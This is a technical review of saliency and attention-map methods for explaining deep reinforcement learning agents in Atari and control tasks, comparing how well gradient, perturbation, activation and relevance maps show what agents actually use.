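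A good score didn't guarantee a readable map, however. The displaced highlights that Pham and Cangelosi saw in Space Invaders also appeared in most of S3TA's other games. In some, such as Boxing and Ice Hockey, the researchers couldn't connect the maps with the scene at all, although the agent had learned to play to some degree. The four heads also changed roles from game to game. For example, the agent's character appeared in the third head's map in Space Invaders and the first head's in Riverraid.

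### Windows that don't overlap

Pham and Cangelosi designed their Interpretable Feature Extractor to remove the displacement. Its first layers use windows that don't overlap, so each cell depends on only one block of the screen. An attention layer then scores each cell and applies a softmax. Ordinary overlapping convolutions combine information from different places only after this step. The agent therefore has a single map that lines up with the frame, and it keeps the overlapping layers that help it learn.

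They trained agents for 50 million frames on each of 57 Atari games. The scores below are relative to human play, which counts as 100%.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 922% | 140% |
| Overlapping windows, with attention | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping windows only | 896% | 134% |
| Non-overlapping, then overlapping | 944% | 157% |

(The paper's table has the two headings the other way round, which must be a mistake. If the median were 922%, half the games would score at least that much, and the mean could be as low as 140% only if other games were far below zero.)

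The aligned map did not measurably reduce performance in these results. Agents with only non-overlapping windows performed just slightly worse, and the full design had the highest median. On six games, the full design also scored slightly higher than S3TA, which needs 200 million frames of training.

The evidence that the maps are better *explanations* is much weaker. Pham and Cangelosi judged them by watching videos, and say that no standard test of interpretability exists. They report clear and accurate maps in all 57 games, whatever the agent's score. This is encouraging evidence that the maps line up with the objects, but weaker evidence that they show why an agent plays well, because agents that play badly have clear maps too.

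This may be because the attention layer scores each cell from its contents alone. A ball in one corner gets the same score as an identical ball beside the paddle, and the softmax only compares these scores. So the map can show which kinds of object the agent has learned to pass on to its later layers, but not whether a particular ball matters at that moment, because the later layers compute that.

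Pham and Cangelosi's transfer experiment fits this reading. They trained an agent on either Krull or H.E.R.O., ran it on the other game, and found that the attention map still worked. They take this as evidence that knowledge carries over between games, but it could also mean that the layer responds to conspicuous shapes in general. The maps failed when agents learned to do nothing, as some did in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. The attention became blurred, and Pham and Cangelosi had to repeat the training on such games.

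### Testing channels instead of patches

Someone who can't retrain the agent and doesn't want a second network can reduce the number of passes by testing each channel of the last feature map instead of each patch of the frame. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, both designed for image classifiers, work this way. They build a weighted sum of channels as Grad-CAM does, but get the weights from these tests instead of from gradients.

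Score-CAM stretches one channel to the size of the frame, uses it as a mask that darkens everything outside the channel's active area, and runs the network on the masked frame. The channel gets a greater weight when the chosen output is higher. Ablation-CAM sets one channel to zero and measures how far the chosen output falls.

DQN's last layer has 64 channels, so either method needs 65 passes per frame, one for each channel plus an ordinary pass. The network of Greydanus and colleagues has 32 channels, so it needs 33 passes, compared with 257 for their blur grid. Scoring every pixel of a larger frame would take more passes, but the number of channels would stay the same.

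Ablation-CAM takes even less computation because it reruns only the layers after the last feature map. In DQN, the convolutional layers take about 7.7 million multiplications and the fully connected layer about 1.6 million, so the 64 tests take about as much computation as 11 full passes. Score-CAM changes the input, so it has to run the whole network for every test.

Testing a channel directly also avoids the cancellation that can make Grad-CAM miss one. In the earlier example, a ball channel has gradients of 1 at its left cell and −1 at its right, which average to 0. If the ball is on the left with an activation of 1, switching the channel off lowers the logit by 1, so Ablation-CAM gives the channel a positive weight and the ball appears. (Ablation-CAM divides the fall by the original output, which reverses the sign if the output is negative. Logits and Q-values often are, so the plain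 fall is a safer choice for agents.)

The picture still has only 7 by 7 cells. Better weights change how much each channel contributes, but they can't separate two objects that activate the same cell. The coarse grid also affects Score-CAM's test, because the stretched mask can be up to 12 pixels out of place near the edge of an 84 by 84 frame. The mask from a channel that responds to the ball may therefore black out the ball and leave the area beside it visible. The channel then gets a low weight because of the stretching, even if the agent depends on it.

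### Value gradients as a training tool

Maps that take little compute to produce are also useful during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use gradient maps this way in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents first learn from recorded experience without rewards, then have to perform a new task after seeing only a small sample of its rewards.

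Sun and colleagues found that such agents generalize much worse from images than from a short list of numbers describing the scene. They attribute this to the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, because it tends to respond to parts of the image that have little to do with how the scene changes. To address this, they take the gradient of the agent's value estimate with respect to each pixel, keep the pixels with the largest gradients and mask the rest. They then train the encoder on both the full frame and the masked one, so that its features from each help predict the next frame's features, given the action, and help identify which action led from one frame to the next.

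In a task where a simulated walker has to stand up, the agent's value estimates followed the actual returns more closely with the new encoder than when it learned from images in the usual way. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because the new encoder also learned to make predictions from unmasked frames. Sun and colleagues report better generalization than earlier methods across 16 control tasks.

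The method is somewhat circular, because the maps come from the value estimate, which relies on the encoder that the maps are supposed to correct. If the encoder responds to the floor at first, the first maps may well mark the floor. The prediction tasks can correct this, since a masked frame that shows only the floor is of little use for working out how the walker moved, and the method computes new maps as the encoder improves.

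## Do the maps show what the agent uses?

A map can be sharp, or resemble human gaze, and still mark regions the agent ignores. Researchers check for this by randomising the network's weights, by deleting or restoring pixels in order of their brightness on the map, and by changing the game.

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The map doesn't depend on what the network learned | Whether the map marks the right regions |
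| Delete or restore pixels | The map ranks pixels badly for this output and this fill | Whether the ranking holds with another fill |
| Change the game state | A claim drawn from the map is wrong, though the map itself may be right | Whether the claim holds in other situations |

### Randomising the weights

If a map shows what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018. They randomised one more layer at a time, working down from the output layer to the input, and made a new map at each step. Some of the methods they tested hardly depended on the weights.

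Huber and colleagues believe they were the first to apply the check to different kinds of perturbation map. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and tested occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blur method. For 1,000 frames from each game, they compared the new maps with the original by brightness ranking, local patterns and edge direction. They counted a map as unchanged if it had only turned into its negative.

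The maps from Occlusion, RISE and SARFA clearly depended on the weights. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, probably because LIME cuts a frame into the same superpixels whatever the weights are. LIME did well on the other two scores.

The blur maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the output layer, which is a serious fault because that layer determines which action the agent takes. To find the cause, they tried two modifications. Covering each place with a black circle instead of a blur made almost no difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared changes in all actions' Q-values, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

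A small example shows how the original score can miss that layer. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units. Blurring the ball lowers both by 2, and blurring an enemy lowers the first by 1 and does not change the second. The trained output layer has weights of 1 and 1 for action A, and 1 and −1 for action B. The replacement layer has weights of −1 and 1 for A, and 1 and 1 for B.

| Output layer | Place blurred | Fall in A | Fall in B | Half the squared change |
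|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Ball | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Trained | Enemy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaced | Ball | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Replaced | Enemy | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The original score produces the same map for both networks, although the ball is the main support for action A in one and has no effect on it in the other. Maps from real networks won't match so exactly, but if the output weights are random, independent and zero on average, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the squared change in the hidden layer. A patch that strongly disturbs the hidden layer will therefore tend to score highly regardless of how the output layer uses that change.

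Huber and colleagues give much the same explanation, and see the result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism that the blur score includes every action. The result does support that criticism, but the new score also keeps the sign of the change, so a region that raises the Q-value no longer looks like one that lowers it. Some of the improvement may come from this.

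The study didn't include activation maps, but we can predict their results. An activation map of DQN's last convolutional layer doesn't depend on the fully connected layer or the output layer, so randomising those two layers leaves the map unchanged, even if the agent chooses different actions. Grad-CAM should change at the first step, because its gradients pass through both layers.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a map shows what the agent uses, because a pattern of noise computed from the weights would also change at every step. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to find methods that don't work at all, and use a different test to rank the rest.

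### Deleting and restoring pixels

Herdt and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on image classifiers, removing or restoring pixels in order of their brightness on the map. These tests also work on agents.

In an insertion test, suppose a frame has four regions, and the ones containing the ball and the paddle each add 0.5 to the output. A map that ranks these two regions first gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 as the regions are restored in order, which average 0.7. A map that ranks them last gives 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.3.

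Both tests also perturb the input, so they may favour perturbation maps. In an occlusion map made with black patches, a patch is bright because blacking it out lowered the output. A deletion test that begins by blacking out the brightest patch therefore repeats the measurement that made the map. For this reason, Huber and colleagues used only insertion, which measures what a region contributes when most others are missing. They restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and ran every test twice, once with the hidden pixels black and once with them set to random values.

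Insertion didn't remove the advantage. Maps made with black patches did best when the hidden pixels were black and very poorly when they were random. Changing the patches to grey or to a blur reversed this, and the maps did about as badly on the black test as random maps. A blur is supposed to avoid the arbitrary choice of a fill colour, but maps made with a blur also depended on how the hidden pixels were filled.

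A comparison between two perturbation methods may therefore reflect their fills more than the methods themselves, and it may also reflect how they were tuned. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, among those that took no more than three seconds per map, kept the ones with the best insertion scores. They had good reason to choose by score, because adjusting settings until the maps look sensible can produce maps that are convincing but wrong. But the final scores come from the same kind of test that was used to choose the settings, so they make the methods look a little better than they are.

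Another difficulty is that the agent has never seen a mostly hidden screen. Some agents gave the fully hidden frame a higher value than the real frame, so a good insertion curve for those frames would have to go down.

### Explaining an action and explaining a value

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, so researchers running an insertion test have to specify which they are measuring. Huber and colleagues measured both. For the situation, they divided the chosen action's Q-value by its Q-value for the original frame. For the action, they estimated its advantage by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions from its own.

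If three actions have Q-values of 12, 10 and 8, the average is 10 and the first action has an advantage of 2. If hiding an enemy raises all three Q-values by 5, the first becomes 17 but its advantage is still 2. The enemy should therefore be marked on a map of the agent's valuation but not on a map of its choice.

No method did well at both. These were the best methods in most of the games:

| | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
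|---|---|---|
| Value of the situation | Occlusion with black patches | Occlusion with grey patches |
| Choice of action | SARFA with black circles | SARFA with a blur |

(In Space Invaders, grey occlusion narrowly beat SARFA in the bottom right cell. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures, but the results there also varied most from frame to frame.)

In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the other methods often marked the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. Both kinds of map could be right, because the score reflects how the game is going but a player doesn't need it to decide where to turn.

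RISE came closest to an all-purpose method, but it was considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA when their settings suited the question. Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can identify in general which region mattered most to a decision, and they advise researchers to decide on their question before choosing a method.

### Claims that nobody had tested

When a region of the map is bright, people usually infer that the agent is aiming at something, avoiding it or preparing for it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers for such claims about agents and found 46 claims in 11 of them.

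| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat brightness as a sign of what the agent is focusing on. Only three were tested with a further experiment. In one of them, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues' accounts of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout had such a test.

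Some claims would be hard to test. One says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could show that the agent had not made this mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are bright on the map, what the agent is supposed to have learned about them, and what behaviour should follow, so that someone can test the prediction by changing the game.

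### Changing the game

The experiments used Toybox, a version of some Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object and then let the game draw the screen. A blur changes the pixels but not the game state, so it can produce an image that the game never would. Moving a wall of bricks in Toybox produces an ordinary frame. Such changes still need care, because moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

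The agents used DQN's convolutional layers and learned with A2C. The researchers made gradient, blur and object maps for the same altered games.

A test in Breakout did not support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels in the bricks. The blur map was bright around a gap, and if the idea were right, the brightness should follow the gap when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the gap instead became fainter on the map as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the brightness still didn't follow the gap.

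This is evidence against the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so an agent that has mostly seen tunnels on one side may respond to them only there, and a faithful map would look like this one. Huber and colleagues similarly object that when such a claim fails, either the map or the person's interpretation of it may be wrong.

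In the maps for the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. In separate tests, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's brightness on the maps stayed close to its usual pattern over time.

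Atrey and colleagues conclude that brightness doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps went with quite different results. That seems right, but although the maps failed to show how the agent would react to a change, they correctly identified something it depended on. They marked the score, which a human player could ignore, and interfering with the score harmed the agent's play.

In Amidar, the researchers thought enemies near the player looked brighter on the maps, and took this as a sign that the agent had learned to watch for close enemies. They recorded distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies nearer and further away. The table gives the range of correlations for each type of map.

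| | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score's brightness and change in reward | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Enemy's brightness and distance, normal play | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.15 to −0.06 |
| Enemy's brightness and distance, enemies moved | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.13 | 0 |

(The text of the paper says that only one of the object-map correlations in the first row is significant, while its table shows three of the four as significant. The distinction matters little, because the p-values treat 1,000 successive time steps as independent, and they aren't.)

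The blur maps come closest to supporting the researchers' first impression. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were close. The link disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance probably wasn't the cause. No type of map did consistently better than the others. Gradient maps had the highest correlations with reward, but even the highest, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation, and their brightness didn't change when the researchers moved an enemy.

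Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. Their own work supports the exploratory use. All three of their hypotheses came from looking at maps or behaviour, and they tested changes to Amidar's score display because the maps had marked it. The evidence against using maps as explanations is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it comes from three claims in two games, but all three claims failed despite looking plausible.

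### Adding up brightness by object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to answer this criticism by turning the maps into numbers and testing what can be predicted from them. They label the pixels of each object in a fixed set of 50 frames, add up the map's values within each object, and average over the frames. The resulting attention profile gives the share of the map that falls on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and so on.

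The main maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it. In most layers of the Atari networks, relevance is divided in proportion to the positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 4, 2 and −3, the first two inputs get 4 and 2 and the third gets nothing. This rule therefore doesn't show evidence *against* an output. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and each map needs only one backward pass.

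To build a profile, the researchers find the units of the 512-unit hidden layer that carry 90% of the output's relevance and make a separate map for each. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.7 and 0.3, and the ball receives 0.5 of the first unit's map and 0.1 of the second's. The ball's entry in the profile is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

They applied this to agents trained with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns). All four algorithms used the same convolutional layers, with ten agents for each algorithm and game. In Breakout, the agents' attention moved early in training from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle under every algorithm, before their performance had improved much. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks, which took up about 60% of the profile by the end, compared with about 20% for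 A2C and PPO.

Based on the profile, changing the bricks should hurt the first pair more. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured about the same number of pixels in the score display and part of the wall, which affected none of the agents.

This is among the best evidence that a saliency map can reveal what an agent uses. The maps led to a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction separated agents with similar scores (QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO). The control shows that not every large change of colour does the same harm. In a follow-up that supports this, shrinking the buffer of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from reduced their attention to the bricks. It also made the DQN agents more robust to the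 new colour, though the effect on QR-DQN was weaker.

The other behavioural checks are less convincing. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly went for the ball that had the larger share of their profile. But the reward favoured one ball, so anyone who knew the rules could have guessed the preference without a map. More usefully, agents that earned nothing for the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes went after it.

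In a simulated task where an arm presses coloured buttons, agents trained with fixed buttons relied mainly on their sense of the arm's position, while agents trained with buttons that moved around gave more attention to the buttons. The researchers suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in how well they had learned their task. The first scored 76.4 on average, while the second mostly hadn't learned the task and scored −4.5.

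### Where the types of map agreed

Beylier and colleagues repeated the Atari and Pong analyses with gradient maps, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the frame) and blur maps. The broad findings held for all three methods. Each algorithm still had its own profile, DQN and QR-DQN still favoured the bricks, and the maps showed the same preferred ball in two-ball Pong.

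The four methods assigned different amounts of relevance to the same parts of the screen. In the Pong games, LRP put most of its relevance on the labelled objects, while the other three put more than 60% on the background. The other three also gave more weight to the agent's displayed score, perhaps because brightness from the paddle spilled onto it when the paddle was near the top. SmoothGrad overstated the importance of the bricks for A2C and PPO, which turned out not to depend on them. With the moving buttons, gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction as LRP, but it was not statistically clear.

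The researchers take LRP's concentration on objects as a reason to prefer it. This focus makes the profiles easier to read, but a method could also highlight objects because they have strong edges and bright pixels, whether or not the agent uses them.

The agreement is also less informative about actions than it seems. For the three alternative methods, the researchers measured changes in the 512 hidden units, not in the output, so randomising the output layer would not change those maps. The maps show what information the network passes to its last layer. Only the recolouring test showed that the agents' play depended on this information.

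### Whether counting by object gets round a coarse grid

An attention profile needs only one number per object. Profiles help when comparing agents, though they don't necessarily make fine maps unnecessary. If every agent sees the same 50 frames, the objects have the same sizes and positions, so any difference between two profiles has to come from the networks. Averaging also smooths out noise from single frames.

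But the sum can't recover detail that the map has lost. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels fills only 4 of the 144 pixels in a square of the stretched 7 by 7 map, so it gets about 3% of the square's brightness, and the rest counts as background. If 16 pixels of the paddle lie in the same square, the paddle gets four times as much brightness as the ball, even if the ball alone activated the cell, so the profile reflects the objects' sizes.

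Blur maps have a milder form of the problem. They show a tiny ball as a much wider spot, and if the logits change in proportion to the brightness removed, only about 5% of the spot falls within the ball's outline. This may be partly why the blur maps put so much weight on the background.

Beylier and colleagues found signs of this bias towards large objects in their maps. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong increased its share of the profile in an untrained network. They also warn that the map's resolution may be too coarse to profile very small parts. So profiles reduce the granularity problem for large, well-separated objects and for comparisons between agents, but not for a ball about to meet a paddle. Beylier and colleagues didn't try a profile based on feature maps, where the problem would be worst.

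### Both kinds of map on the same agent

Few studies directly compare feature-map methods with perturbation. One master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022), applies the same deletion test to several methods on two Breakout agents. Both agents have DQN's layers, but one averages 38 points and the other 380.

At every step of a whole game, the method maps the real frame, the program deletes the pixels that are brightest on the map, and the agent acts on what is left. Each method's score is the smallest share of pixels whose deletion brings the agent below 5% of its normal performance, so lower is better. Helmboldt tried deleting up to 10% of the pixels.

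| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME, with one way of making superpixels | not reached | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

On the stronger agent, LIME needed about half as many deletions as Grad-CAM, which favours perturbation. But the plain gradient did about as well as LIME, and LRP did much better than both, even though the test ought to suit a perturbation method. On the weaker agent, Grad-CAM always marked the same strip at the top of the screen, an area irrelevant to the game.

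Grad-CAM's coarse grid could explain much of its result on the stronger agent. If Helmboldt took the map from the last convolutional layer, as is usual, each square covers 2% of the frame, so deleting the ball means deleting most of a square. LRP can remove the ball and little else, because 0.5% of the frame is about 35 pixels. This explanation fits Helmboldt's description of Grad-CAM removing large patches in roughly the right places.

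These figures are weak evidence for several reasons. Each one rests on a single game per deletion level, and the weaker agent's score sometimes doubled when pixels were missing. The figures record the first time the score falls below a threshold, so a chance dip in a noisy curve can determine the result, as it did for LRP's 0.3%. The test also favors any map that highlights the ball, since no agent can play Breakout without it. A simple ball detector would do very well even though it uses no information about the agent.

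In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) also favour perturbation, based on a different test. They use the map to find the action that each feature of the screen supports most. They then reconstruct an action by choosing the one supported by the most features near the agent. If three nearby features support going north and two support going east, the reconstruction is "north". The agreement score is the share of frames in which the reconstruction matches the action the agent takes.

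The researchers report that perturbation maps reconstruct actions significantly better than the alternatives they tried in Atari games, and better than earlier work with an attention network. But those alternatives were gradient methods and did not include Grad-CAM or activation maps. The vote also relies on a distance rule that the researchers wrote for each game, because the maps often marked food or ghosts that they considered too far away to matter. A distant ghost may affect a Q-value, so the rule could be correcting a map that was already accurate. High agreement shows that the map and the rule together predict the agent's moves.

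Blur maps also did much better than Grad-CAM in the other direct comparison, a grid-world test by Xing and colleagues, but the researchers had assumed which tiles mattered.

This evidence is very limited, coming from one thesis on two agents in one game and one study of a simple grid world. Both used Grad-CAM, and neither tested a plain activation map. The recolouring test would be a good way to fill that gap because its answer is already known. It would show whether activation maps of the DQN and A2C agents in Breakout can also be used to identify the agents that fail when the bricks change colour.
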